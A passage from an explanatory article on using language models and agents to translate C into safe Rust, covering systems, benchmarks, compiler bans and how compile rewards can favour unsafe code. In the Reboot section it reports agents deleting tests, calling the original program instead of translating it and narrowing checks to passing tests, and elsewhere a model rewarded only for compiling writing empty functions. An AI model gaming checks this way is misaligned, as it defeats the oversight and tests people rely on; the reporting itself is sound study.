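The second check was whether the program worked after each change. Sartakov ran iodine over a real network for at least 30 seconds, downloaded files through it and measured its speed. If it failed, the old and new versions of the function logged their behavior on the same input, and the model received the first differences between the logs. This process caught errors that the compiler could not, including a missing zero byte at the end of a string and timeouts on host names that weren't valid UTF-8.

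The first obstacle came from C2Rust, which translates each C file separately, so a struct that several files share becomes several Rust types with the same name. One network address type appeared in six files. Rust treats these duplicate types as incompatible, which blocked changes to any function that used them, then to its callers, and so on. Someone had to merge the duplicates before the port could proceed.

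The program also needed temporary adapters during the port, because safe versions of its text encoders existed early on but older code still required C function pointers. Each adapter accepted raw pointers, built slices and called the safe encoder, and each added another mutable global. An intermediate version can therefore contain unsafe code that neither the C program nor the finished port needs.

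Sartakov left the mutable globals until last because putting data behind locks can cause deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. When he converted three globals in the iodine client to `Mutex` at once, the program compiled and connected but transferred no data. He then converted them one at a time, running a full test after each, and found two faulty locking patterns. Safe Rust permits deadlocks, so these appeared only when the program ran. The C original could not have had them because it did not lock those globals.

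The port covered 168 functions and 37 mutable globals and took a developer 37 hours over four days. Its final scores were 95% on SAFE% but only 57% on RUST%, the measure that covers raw pointer arithmetic and unchecked memory operations.

Sartakov reports that the choice of model had little effect, and that Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, needed the fewest attempts. He takes this as a sign that the checks affect the work more than the model does. However, his report covers only one program and one developer, who handled the tasks that the loop could not.

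### An unsafe first draft from the model

SACTOR, a 2025 system, keeps the two stages, but its first draft comes from a language model instead of C2Rust. The model translates the C code into Rust that stays close to the original and may be unsafe, then rewrites that version as ordinary Rust without unsafe blocks. After each function, SACTOR links the new Rust to the remaining C code through the foreign function interface (FFI) and tests the combined program.

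Its developers used 200 short programs from two collections. With GPT-4o, the first drafts averaged 92% unsafe code for one collection and 43% for the other. None of the successful second drafts contained unsafe code, but the success rate fell from 83% to 78% on one collection and from 90% to 84% on the other. On 50 samples from CRust-Bench, a benchmark of larger C projects, it fell from 85% to 52%.

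The test method caused some of the trouble. A library for balanced search trees compares its entries through `void*` pointers, which a Rust programmer would replace with generics. SACTOR can translate in small steps because it keeps the old and new code working together. But it tests the Rust function by calling it from C, and C can't call a generic function, so the library's main part stayed unsafe.

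### What stays unsafe

ENCRUST failed to translate only 39 of the 1,097 Coreutils functions it attempted, yet half of the unsafe lines in those programs remained. A translation that compiles and passes the tests counts as a success even if it still contains unsafe code, as the callers of `gettext_quote` do. The agent doesn't re-examine functions that no longer have wrappers unless they are part of one of its other tasks. Failed functions also keep their old bodies, but they are probably not the main cause of the remaining unsafe lines.

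Removing mutable globals and rewriting functions that had failed before appear to be the hardest changes for the agent. It completed 35 of 38 conversions to safe structs, where the new types were clear and most edits were local, but removed only 227 of 363 globals and rewrote 174 of 263 functions. The global and function tasks also took about twice as many rounds as the struct conversions. A global may be used in many files, and every use must change before the program compiles again. If the agent misses one, the build fails, and the agent has to find and fix the remaining uses before its 40 rounds run out.

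Some unsafe code in iodine depends on the C library function `getopt`, which reads a program's command-line options and returns part of its result in global variables. A Rust lock can't protect these variables because the C library writes to them directly. The remedy is to read the options with Rust's own library instead, which means rewriting the start of both the client and the server. Sartakov postponed this because only the `main` functions use those variables, and only from a single thread.

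He considers the remaining pointer arithmetic inherent to working with C. That is plausible for the code that communicates with the network device, but some of the arithmetic steps through the server's table of connected users, an array that the original program allocated with C's functions. At least this part looks avoidable, because iodine is a complete program with no outside C code that needs to share the table, so a `Vec` could hold it. Switching to a `Vec` would require changing every function that uses the table, and the port left those accesses as they were.

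### Whether the result is still a C program

A common objection to starting from C2Rust's output is that C's structure survives even where the unsafe code does not. Hong and Ryu's fraction example shows how. The C function writes its result through a pointer and returns a code for success or failure. Replacing the raw pointers with references gives a safe function:

```rust
fn frac_to_int(f: &Frac, res: &mut i32) -> i32
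```

A caller who forgets to check the return code will still read whatever `res` held before the call. A Rust programmer would return an `Option<i32>`, so the caller has to handle failure before using the number. Removing unsafe code doesn't lead to that version, because the compiler already accepts the one with `res`.

The measurements partly support the objection. Warnings from Clippy, which flags unusual Rust as well as suspicious code, fell by 22% across ENCRUST's 15 programs, while unsafe lines fell by 38%. Warnings rose in four of the programs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that PR2's output may be hard to read and maintain.

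Hong and Ryu add more passes. They treat result pointers as another C idiom, with a dedicated analysis to find them and a transformation to replace them. Gao and colleagues likewise propose adding a later pass for readability and changing function signatures along whole call chains.

Sartakov enforces good style at every step by treating violations of his five rules as build errors. His port also shows that a stepwise process can include some redesign. The steepest improvement in his figures came from replacing four duplicate structs of function pointers and eight adapters with a single `enum`. But his rules govern signatures, buffers, globals and library calls, and a program could satisfy all of them while keeping the C program's division into functions and its data layout. He lists redesigning shared state and replacing C libraries as future work, and expects both to require reasoning about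 the entire program.

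## Asking for safe Rust from the start

A translator can also skip the unsafe draft and have the model write safe Rust directly from the C code. SpeC2Rust and PtrTrans, which left almost no unsafe code in the comparisons above, both work this way. Developers steer the model with anything from a line in the prompt to a compiler setting that rejects every unsafe block. The stricter methods generally leave less unsafe code, but none guarantees that the program behaves like the original, and a strict ban can leave the translation without some of the original's features.

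### A request in the prompt

The weakest method is to ask for safe Rust in the prompt. Schesch and Ernst, in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, describe ACTOR, a system from Amazon and the University of Washington that gives a whole C project to a general-purpose coding agent, such as Amazon's Kiro or Claude Code. The prompt for libraries is 166 words long, and most of it concerns matching the C program's output, including its bugs, and keeping its function signatures. The request for safety is the single line "Use safe Rust internally where possible". A second prompt then has the agent test its translation against the C code.

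The words "where possible" leave the agent to decide when safe Rust is possible. On the TRACTOR benchmark, where libraries must keep their C interface, about half of the lines that ACTOR wrote with Kiro were unsafe. Schesch and Ernst attribute most of this unsafe code to the interface, either directly or because raw pointers spread from it into the library's internal code.

They also gave GPT-5.4 similar instructions in two settings. The share of unsafe lines was 10% when the model translated each program in a single reply and 39% when it worked as an agent that could compile and test its code. But the agent's code was much more likely to work. Excluding SPHINCS+, a single program that supplies 128 of the benchmark's 338 cases, the agent passed 200 of the remaining 210 cases and the single replies passed 154. Some of the extra unsafe code was probably needed for the libraries to link with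 C.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of the safety request. Schesch and Ernst removed other parts of the prompt one at a time and compared test results, not unsafe code. Removing the instruction to compile and fix errors cut the number of passes with Claude Code from 319 to 249 of 338. They also tried the prompt for executables, which doesn't mention a C interface, on the libraries. Only 4 of 149 passed, because the agent wrote ordinary Rust that C programs could not link to. A prompt's interface requirements may therefore affect the amount of unsafe code more than the word "safe" does.

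### Rules and examples

A more specific prompt specifies which Rust construct to use in place of each C idiom. For example, a rule might replace `malloc` with `Box`, or a pointer that may be null with an `Option`. IRENE, a 2025 system, retrieves rules to guide the translation, then uses error messages to refine the result. Intel's translator, IDEAS, uses a prompt of about 3,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) that describes several such replacements.

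A rule helps only if the prompt has enough information for the model to apply it. The right replacement for `malloc`, for example, depends on how the program uses the memory. The C declaration often doesn't show this, so IDEAS also adds examples of how the C program uses the code. In one of Intel's examples, a struct has a field `void *hash_table`, which could point to anything. Only a function elsewhere shows that it points to a `stbds_hash_index`. When the prompt included that function, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the field the safe type `Option<Box<stbds_hash_index>>` in all ten attempts.

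Rules can also block a tempting shortcut. The guide for the Bun port from Zig, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes, includes this one: "Do NOT reach for raw pointers just to silence borrowck". (Borrowck is the borrow checker.) Instead, the model should copy out the length or index it needs, let the borrow end, and borrow again. Take this code, where `buf` is a growable array of bytes:

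```rust
let first = &mut buf[0];
*first = buf.len() as u8;
```

The compiler rejects it because the second line reads `buf` while `first` still holds a mutable reference into it. Turning `first` into a raw pointer would get past the borrow checker. So does reading the length first, with no unsafe code:

```rust
let n = buf.len();
let first = &mut buf[0];
*first = n as u8;
```

### A tool that reports unsafe code

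An agent may not follow its instructions throughout a long task, so some systems check its code as it works. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (Le-Anh, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents RustPrint, which writes documentation for the C project and then uses it to guide the translation. The translating agent has one tool that compiles its code and another, `detect_unsafe`, that finds unsafe regions for it to revise. A later agent that restores missing features uses the same tools.

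The researchers tested RustPrint on eight C projects of 11,400 to 83,700 lines. With GPT-5.4, 99.4% of the public functions and other interfaces could be used without `unsafe`, and 98.5% of the files had no unsafe blocks. The translations passed 98.7% of their tests. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much `detect_unsafe` contributed.

An experiment on C++ does isolate a check of this kind. In *Req2Rust*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend their work on His2Trans to C++ projects. Their system lists the behaviour that the Rust version must preserve, designs a Rust project around that list and generates a first draft. Three checkers, one each for compiler errors, changed behaviour and unsafe code, then report problems to an agent, which edits the code.

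The unsafe-code checker separates unsafe code that the program needs at its boundaries, such as calls to C++ services, from unsafe code that the agent could replace. In a URI parser, for example, the draft used raw pointer arithmetic to mark the start and end of each piece of text. After the checker reported this, the agent replaced the arithmetic with a safe function that takes positions in the input.

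The researchers ran the system on seven C++ projects with different checkers switched off.

| Version | Projects that compiled | Tests passed | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 0 of 7 | 0% | 3.3% |
| No unsafe-code checker | 7 of 7 | 91.9% | 5.0% |
| No behaviour checker | 7 of 7 | 28.1% | 1.3% |
| All three checkers | 7 of 7 | 91.9% | 1.8% |

*Req2Rust* defines the unsafe rate only as the amount of unsafe usage in the project, so its definition may not match the one used elsewhere. The unsafe-code checker removed nearly two thirds of the unsafe code without lowering the test score. Without the checker, repairs left more unsafe code than the first draft had, as they did in His2Trans. But the version with the least unsafe code failed most of its tests, because nothing had restored the missing behaviour.

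Claude Code shows a similar pattern. Using the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, it had an unsafe rate of 0.3% on these projects but passed only 69.5% of the tests. Much of the shortfall came from one messaging library, `paho.mqtt.cpp`. Claude Code translated it without unsafe code but changed functions that the tests call, and passed 3.3% of that library's tests. Without that library, its average is 10 points below Req2Rust's instead of 22.

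### A safe interface fixed in advance

Another method is to give the model function signatures that already use safe types. If a function must accept a slice, the signature has already settled whether to keep a raw pointer.

*CRUST-Bench* (2025) tests this with 100 C projects from GitHub that average 958 lines. For each project, people wrote a safe Rust interface and adapted the C tests to it. The interfaces specify function signatures, data structures and ownership, and 56% of the functions take references. The model must write the function bodies.

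The first results were poor, with OpenAI's o1 solving 15 projects in a single attempt and 37 after repairs. The most common errors were type mismatches and violations of the ownership and borrowing rules, and some models left functions unfinished. Later systems did much better. The 2025 scores below are out of 100 projects. Schesch and Ernst excluded 13 projects with faulty tests, so their 2026 scores are out of 87.

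| System | Without the benchmark's tests | Repairing failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| o1 | 15 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| GPT-5 | 43 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 87 | 64 of 87 |
| ACTOR with Kiro | 56 of 87 | 82 of 87 |

The score of 56 understates how well ACTOR translates C. Schesch and Ernst examined the 26 projects that it solved only when it could see the tests. In 21 of them, a test required behavior that the C program doesn't have. For example, one C library prints a newline after each entry, but the Rust test fails if the newline is there. The other five translations had real errors. So part of the improvement to 82 comes from following the tests rather than translating the C code more accurately.

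About 1% of the lines in ACTOR's translations were unsafe on CRUST-Bench, which uses safe interfaces, compared with 50% on TRACTOR, which uses C-compatible ones. The benchmarks also contain different programs, but the gap supports Schesch and Ernst's view that the C interface accounts for most of ACTOR's unsafe code. The 1% on CRUST-Bench shows that a safe interface doesn't rule out unsafe code.

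A person normally has to write these interfaces, which is a large part of the design work, but this may become less necessary. The ORBIT system, described earlier, left only slightly more unsafe code when it designed the interfaces itself than when it used ones written by experts.

### A compiler ban

The strongest method is a single line at the top of the code:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
```

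With this line in place, the compiler reports an error wherever it finds an unsafe block, an unsafe function or an implementation of an unsafe trait. A weaker setting, `deny`, does the same but lets a programmer make exceptions for individual functions. With `forbid`, trying to make an exception is also an error. An agent that can edit the whole file could still delete the line. In IDEAS, the model can't do this because ordinary software controls where its code goes.

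The ban also covers the `no_mangle` attribute, so a library that must keep its C interface needs a separate part without the ban. Raw pointers are still allowed, as long as the code doesn't read or write through them.

At the top of a package's main file, the line covers that package but not its dependencies. A model could therefore remove an unsafe call by switching to a package that makes the same call internally. This may be an improvement if experienced developers maintain the package and many programs use it, but users still have to trust its unsafe code. Even a program with no added packages relies on the standard library. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports that Microsoft researchers found bugs there that let safe code cause undefined behaviour.

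### Separating the safe core from the C boundary

IDEAS translates a C program one function, data structure or global variable at a time, starting with those that the others depend on. The model writes a safe Rust version of each, which must compile under this ban on unsafe code. If it doesn't compile, IDEAS prompts the model again.

To test a partial translation, IDEAS puts wrappers around the safe code so that the remaining C code can call it. Another program generates each wrapper's signature from the C declaration, and the model fills in the body. IDEAS rejects the result if the model has changed a single byte of the signature. Wrappers may use unsafe code, but IDEAS keeps that code out of the prompts for the safe core. Once the whole program is in Rust, the wrappers can be removed if no other C code needs them.

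ENCRUST also uses wrappers, but it starts from C2Rust's data structures and adds safe copies of some of them. IDEAS designs safe data structures from the start. A poor early design choice can cause problems in all the code that depends on it, so the model also writes functions that convert each structure from C to Rust and back, and a test that checks that no data is lost. Intel warns that a model could write tests that always pass.

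Intel tried IDEAS on 80 programs from the TRACTOR benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 translations passed all their tests, and 75 did when the model could use test failures to correct its work. With GPT-5.4, the counts were 63 and 70. The translations contain no unsafe code outside their wrappers. When ACTOR used Kiro on largely the same programs, between 31% and 67% of its lines were unsafe, depending on the group. The systems differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that much of ACTOR's unsafe code was avoidable, even while keeping a C interface.

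Intel also translated a much larger program, a command-line tool built on `libgit2`, a library that implements the version-control system Git. This time IDEAS had no tests. Claude Opus 4.6 turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe blocks, for roughly $2,500. The model never needed more than five attempts in a row to produce code that compiled.

The result compiled but didn't fully work. The `git help` command ran, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. One cause was that the program compared two pointers' addresses instead of the data they pointed to. This comparison was always false, but safe Rust allows it. The model had also left several file functions as stubs. A developer working with Claude Sonnet 4.6 got `git blame` to match the original in about eight hours, for another $6.50 in model fees.

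Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes a simpler process used for `giflib`, a C library that reads GIF images. According to a Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), Google's engineers had its Gemini model translate about 3,000 lines of C while keeping the names that C programs use. The engineers still had to correct how the code handled pointer ownership and lifetimes, especially at the boundary with C.

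The engineers then ran both versions on more than 30 million real GIF files and checked that the decoded images matched exactly. They also ran a fuzzer for six days, which found two faults in the C library. An earlier patch had introduced one of them, a write past the end of a buffer. Outside researchers later reported this bug publicly as CVE-2026-26740, but Google had already switched its own systems to the Rust version.

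The Rust library is about as fast as the C one, and Google removed the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding. Without the sandboxes, a mistake in any unsafe code left at the boundary with C could do more damage. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) also concludes that such translations still need human oversight.

### Six interpreters without unsafe blocks

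*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a complete ban. Their system, Reboot, used Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to translate six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language.

A large program written from scratch normally can't run until most of it exists. Reboot avoids this by first making the C program smaller. For `mujs`, a JavaScript interpreter, agents removed features from the C code step by step until it could do little more than print text. They translated this version to Rust and then restored the features in 16 steps, testing the Rust program after each one. Because each step concerns a feature instead of a function or file, the agents can reorganise the Rust code as they go.

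They used this freedom to restructure the part of `mujs` that handles regular expressions (text search patterns). On an error, the C code jumps out of several functions at once, so it keeps pointers to its temporary memory in a shared struct that the error handler uses to free that memory. The Rust version changes the signature of every function that can fail so that it returns a `Result`, which holds either a value or an error, and Rust frees the memory automatically.

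In Reboot, one agent reviews the code and rejects any that contains unsafe blocks, while another runs the tests. A manager agent reads their reports and decides the next step. If the agents get stuck, the system asks a person for advice.

All six translations contained no unsafe blocks or raw pointers and passed every test the agents had been given. The researchers had also written tests that the agents never saw.

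| Interpreter | Lines of C | Time | Cost | Human interventions | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `awk` | 6,332 | 36 hours | $714 | 1 | 79% |
| `gnu-bc` | 7,525 | 28 hours | $463 | 1 | 79% |
| `wren` | 8,325 | 46 hours | $950 | 8 | 92% |
| `picoc` | 8,486 | 46 hours | $971 | 4 | 70% |
| `mujs` | 17,090 | 45 hours | $958 | 4 | 75% |
| `pocketpy` | 23,271 | 91 hours | $1,782 | 11 | 62% |

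Each intervention took about five minutes, and the person gave instructions without writing code. Most of the instructions were to keep going or to follow the rules. In one case, an agent had deleted 21 tests instead of copying them to the Rust version.

A strict ban can require intervention, as it did twice with `picoc`, which runs a subset of C. The reviewer found 83 unsafe blocks in the translation, and the translating agent replied that calls to the operating system required them. The user disagreed and told it to use established packages that offer safe versions of these calls. That removed most of the blocks from `picoc` itself, although such packages contain unsafe code.

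Four unsafe blocks remained, inside functions with safe signatures, and the user rejected those too. Two of the affected calls were `fork`, which starts a copy of the running process, and `ftruncate`, which changes the length of an open file. The user decided that the Rust version should stop with an error message if a program calls either one. The translation then had no unsafe blocks, but it no longer supported `fork` or `ftruncate` as the original did. The unsafe code for those calls was avoidable only if `picoc` users don't need them.

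The researchers also ran Reboot without removing and restoring features. On the five programs it finished, the share of hidden tests passed fell by 6 to 20 percentage points. It failed twice on `pocketpy`, which runs a subset of Python. In the first attempt, the translating agent called the original C program instead of translating it, and after it was caught, the manager gave up. In the second, the manager told the checking agents to look only at the tests that already passed.

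### Starting from scratch or from C2Rust

Schesch and Ernst conclude that starting from scratch works better than repairing an unsafe translation. The evidence is strongest when the measure is how much unsafe code remains. Reboot's developers tested it on `tail` and `split`, two command-line programs that C2SaferRust had already translated from C2Rust's output. Both systems' translations passed all the tests.

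| Program | Lines of C | Reboot: lines of Rust | C2SaferRust: lines of Rust | Reboot: raw pointer declarations | C2SaferRust: raw pointer declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tail` | 1,758 | 2,511 | 11,663 | 0 | 297 |
| `split` | 1,349 | 2,163 | 11,324 | 0 | 214 |

Reboot used a newer and stronger model, which accounts for some of the difference. C2SaferRust also had to start from code several times longer than the original.

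The evidence on correct behaviour is more mixed. ACTOR with Kiro passed 325 of the 338 TRACTOR cases, and C2Rust passed 204. However, C2Rust failed all 128 SPHINCS+ cases because two C files declare the same function with different return types and C2Rust copied both declarations. On the other 210 cases, C2Rust passed 204 and ACTOR passed 197, which suggests that C2Rust's literal translation is at least as accurate on programs it can handle.

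Some of ACTOR's failures are arguably improvements. In three cases, the C program ignored everything after a zero byte in its input, while the Rust version read all of it. That counts as an error only if someone relies on the old behaviour.

How much code a tool translates at once also matters. ACTOR translates a whole program at once, while C2SaferRust and SmartC2Rust divide it into parts. C2SaferRust passed 154 of the 338 TRACTOR cases, and some of its failures occurred because it changed function signatures that C programs needed. SmartC2Rust passed only 40, but the benchmark suits it badly because the tool can't translate libraries without extra manual work.

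SmartC2Rust's own 21 test programs give a fairer comparison. *Agentic translation of C to Rust*, another version of Schesch and Ernst's article, reports that the whole-program agent passed 95% of the tests with no unsafe lines, while SmartC2Rust passed all of them with eight unsafe lines. On small programs, then, translating in parts can work just as well.

An agent that can see the whole program may do better on larger programs. According to Schesch and Ernst, the TRACTOR evaluators ran six translators on `libgit2`, and only ACTOR's output came close to being correct. ACTOR's prompts had been tuned on the benchmark programs, but the evaluators chose `libgit2` themselves.

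Both approaches can check their results against the compiled C program, but they differ in how soon they can start. C2Rust's output can usually be tested straight away, though its translation of `picoc` failed all 154 tests. A translator that starts from scratch must first create something that runs, either by shrinking the program, as Reboot does, or by linking finished parts to the remaining C code, as IDEAS can. When Intel translated the `libgit2` tool without tests, the faults weren't found until someone ran the finished program.

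## Compilation as feedback and as a training reward

Compiling a translation usually takes seconds and needs no tests, so it is the easiest check to automate. Many of the systems described above send compiler errors back to the model to fix, and some researchers train models to write code that compiles. But the compiler accepts unsafe code as well as safe code. If unsafe translations compile more easily, a process that keeps whatever compiles will favor unsafe code, even if nobody intends it to.

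Evidence that compiler feedback leads models to write more unsafe code is mixed. When small models translate operating system and industrial code, adding a repair loop usually raises both the share of translations that compile and the share that contain unsafe code. The few published training experiments don't show this pattern. In one, a model rewarded only for compilation learned the shortcut of writing functions that do nothing.

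### The selection argument

The argument has four premises:

1. An unsafe translation of a given piece of C is more likely to compile than a safe one.
2. The compile check gives the same result for both when they compile.
3. The model sometimes writes safe translations and sometimes unsafe ones.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write whatever earned a reward.

If all four conditions hold, the share of unsafe code grows. An ordinary build treats safe and unsafe code alike. Unsafe translations of pointer-heavy C plausibly compile more often, because a raw pointer needs no owner or lifetime. How often the model writes each kind depends on the model and the C code.

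Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of a model's translations contain unsafe code, and that 60% of the unsafe translations compile but only 30% of the safe ones do. Out of 100 translations, 12 unsafe and 24 safe ones compile, so a third of those that compile are unsafe. If training then produces a new model with this mix, and the pass rates stay the same, half of the new model's compiling translations will be unsafe.

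| Round | Unsafe share of 100 translations | Unsafe ones that compile | Safe ones that compile | Unsafe share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 30 | 15 | 67% |

The ratio of unsafe to safe code doubles in each round because the unsafe pass rate is twice the safe one. If the pass rates were 95% and 90%, the first round would raise the unsafe share only from 20% to 21%. Training therefore shifts a model little toward unsafe code if it already writes safe Rust well. A model that never writes unsafe code stays at 0%, whatever the pass rates.

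Discarding failed translations and generating new ones until one compiles is equivalent to one round. With these numbers, a third of the accepted translations would be unsafe, however many attempts each one took. Training can compound the effect over many rounds. A repair loop can also turn a safe draft into an unsafe one, because the model edits its failed draft.

The calculation assumes the same C code throughout, and the effect can reverse across different programs. In the plain-prompt results cited earlier, *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had an unsafe rate of 3% and a compile rate of 68% on contest programs, compared with 47% and 10% on kernel functions. In an equal mix of the two, about 25% of the translations would contain unsafe code. Keeping only those that compile would leave mostly contest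 programs, and the unsafe share would fall to about 9% if unsafe code made no difference to compilation within either group. A compile filter on training data can thus reduce unsafe code simply by removing programs that are hard to translate.

### How GRPO uses a group of eight

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The two translation experiments below both use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. TRAVEL, the system from the study just mentioned, samples eight translations of each C function. Each one gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

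```text
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose the reward is 1 for code that compiles and 0 for code that doesn't. If two of the eight translations are unsafe and both compile, while two of the six safe ones compile, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The four translations that compile get an advantage of +1, and the four that fail get −1. Training then makes both unsafe translations and two of the safe ones more likely, and the other four safe ones less likely.

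If all eight translations compile, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns only from functions on which its attempts get different rewards. Because GRPO compares translations of the same function, an easy contest program can't displace a hard kernel function within a group, as it could in a filtered collection.

GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point. The mix would therefore change more slowly than the table of rounds shows, but in the same direction.

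### Repair loops and the unsafe rate

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) describes an early repair loop for translation into Rust. The tool first applies fixes suggested in the compiler's messages, such as adding `mut` to a variable that the program changes. If errors remain, it sends them to the model and asks for a new translation, with up to 20 attempts in all.

VERT then checks whether the model's translation behaves like the original program. It compiles the original to WebAssembly, a low-level format that many languages can target, and converts that to Rust with fixed rules. The result is unreadable, but it serves as the reference for the comparison. With Anthropic's Claude 2, the share of translations that passed randomised tests rose from 31% to 54% across programs in C, C++ and Go. VERT prompts the model for safe Rust and filters out unsafe output, so its results can't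 show whether repair encourages unsafe code.

The TRAVEL researchers used an adapted version, which they call Vert, as one of their baselines. It applies the compiler's proposed fixes and then gives the model the updated code with any remaining errors. Their description mentions no filter for safe Rust. This is how it compares with the plain prompt on the 100 Huawei functions and 107 kernel functions:

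| Code | Model | Compiled: plain prompt | Compiled: Vert | Unsafe rate: plain prompt | Unsafe rate: Vert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 20% | 40% | 22% | 33% |
| Huawei | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20% | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Huawei | CodeGemma-7B | 9% | 22% | 12% | 25% |
| Kernel | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 6.54% | 14.02% | 28.04% | 26.17% |
| Kernel | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.28% | 28.97% | 46.73% | 60.75% |
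| Kernel | CodeGemma-7B | 2.80% | 9.35% | 15.89% | 18.69% |

The compilation rate rose in all six comparisons, and the unsafe rate rose in five. The three models together made 621 translations with each method. The number that compiled rose from 70 to 153, and the number with unsafe code rose from 156 to 216.

Larger models followed the same pattern. In *Integrating Rules and Semantics for LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translation*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran Vert on the Huawei functions with the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. For the 14B model, the compilation rate rose from 20% to 53% and the unsafe rate from 29% to 43%. For the 32B model, the compilation rate rose from 27% to 61% and the unsafe rate from 33% to 53%.

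These figures fit the selection argument but don't prove it, because the unsafe rate includes translations that failed to compile. With Vert, 31 of the 7B model's kernel translations compiled and 65 contained unsafe code. All 31 could be among the 42 translations without unsafe code. For the 32B model on Huawei code, 61 translations compiled but only 47 were free of unsafe code, so at least 14 of those that compiled contained some. Neither study gives separate compilation rates for safe and unsafe translations.

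The pattern disappears on contest programs. Vert raised the 7B model's compilation success rate from 68% to 77% without changing its unsafe rate. For CodeGemma, both rates fell slightly. For the 3B model, the unsafe rate rose from 0.19% to 6.99% while the compilation rate fell from 36% to 22%, so unsafe code did not help that model compile more programs overall.

### How an error message can lead to unsafe code

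Compiler messages may themselves steer a model towards `unsafe`. Suppose a C program has a global counter and the model's first draft copies it literally:

```rust
static mut COUNT: i32 = 0;

fn tick() {
    COUNT += 1;
}
```

The compiler rejects this and explains that using a mutable static requires an unsafe context. The shortest repair does what the message asks:

```rust
fn tick() {
    unsafe { COUNT += 1; }
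}
```

A safe repair would make `COUNT` an atomic integer, but that would mean changing its declaration and every other use of it. Such cases may be common. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the unsafe code in its translations of contest programs came from global variables, not raw pointers.

The example also shows a problem with the unsafe rate. The first draft already contains the unsafe operation and lacks only the `unsafe` keyword, so a study that searches for the keyword would count the draft as safe and the repaired version as unsafe. Some of the increase under Vert may come from repairs that only add the keyword.

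### Repairs that avoid unsafe code

More translations can compile without an increase in unsafe code. IRENE, Luo and colleagues' rule-guided system, also includes a round of compiler feedback. Its prompts contain the rules, a similar translation as an example, and the model's own summary of the program's inputs, outputs and purpose.

With the 32B model on Huawei functions, 63% of IRENE's translations compiled and 15% contained unsafe code, compared with 61% and 53% for Vert. Therefore, at least 48% of IRENE's translations compiled without unsafe code, while at most 47% of Vert's did. The true difference is probably much larger.

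IRENE helped the smaller models less. Of the TRAVEL study's 621 translations of Huawei and kernel functions with IRENE, 161 compiled and 178 contained unsafe code. Slightly more translations compiled than with Vert and fewer contained unsafe code, but more contained unsafe code than with the plain prompt. When Luo and colleagues removed IRENE's feedback step, the compilation rate on contest programs fell by an average of 12 percentage points. They don't report unsafe rates for that test, so the separate effect of the feedback on unsafe code is unknown.

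In SafeTrans, a larger test on easier code, Farrukh and colleagues instructed six models to translate 2,653 C solutions to contest problems into safe Rust. When a translation failed to compile, the model first received the compiler's errors. For errors that persisted, it received an explanation of the broken rule, with examples of wrong and corrected code. The researchers wrote these explanations for the eight most frequent errors, including two kinds of borrowing conflict.

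| Model | Failed to compile at first | Repaired | Repaired programs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 558 | 93.5% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 579 | 89.8% | 47.1% |
| Codestral | 906 | 85.8% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1,743 | 62.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3 | 1,884 | 58.1% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1,836 | 55.6% | 33.7% |

For every model, more than half of the repaired programs failed their tests. Farrukh and colleagues conclude that models often fail to preserve a program's intended behavior while fixing its errors. SafeTrans then ran another repair loop with test failures as feedback. By the end, 80% of GPT-4o's translations were correct, up from 54% before any repair.

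Unsafe code remained rare, with 0.89% to 4.4% of translations containing an unsafe block, depending on the model. Farrukh and colleagues don't separate the rates before and after repair, but the overall rate limits how many repaired programs could contain unsafe blocks. For GPT-4o, about 48 programs (1.8%) contained them, and compiler feedback repaired 522 programs. Even if all 48 were repaired programs, more than 90% of the repairs produced code without unsafe blocks.

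### Training on compilation alone

*Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of a compile reward. Its system, DepTrans, uses a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce example answers from about 83,000 examples of translation, error detection and repair.

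The researchers then used GRPO on 2,680 further samples. Of these, 2,370 were separate functions, mainly from contest programs, and 310 came from projects that exist in both C and Rust. The reward has two parts:

```text
reward = 1 / (1 + compiler errors) + alignment score
```

The first part of the reward is 1 for code that compiles, 0.5 for code with one error and 0.1 for code with nine, so the model gets some credit for reducing the number of errors. The alignment score is the share of unit tests passed. Where tests can't run, as with functions from the larger projects, the score is CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the code resembles a reference Rust version.

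Feng and colleagues trained the model with different weights on the two parts and tested each version on 145 functions from two projects.

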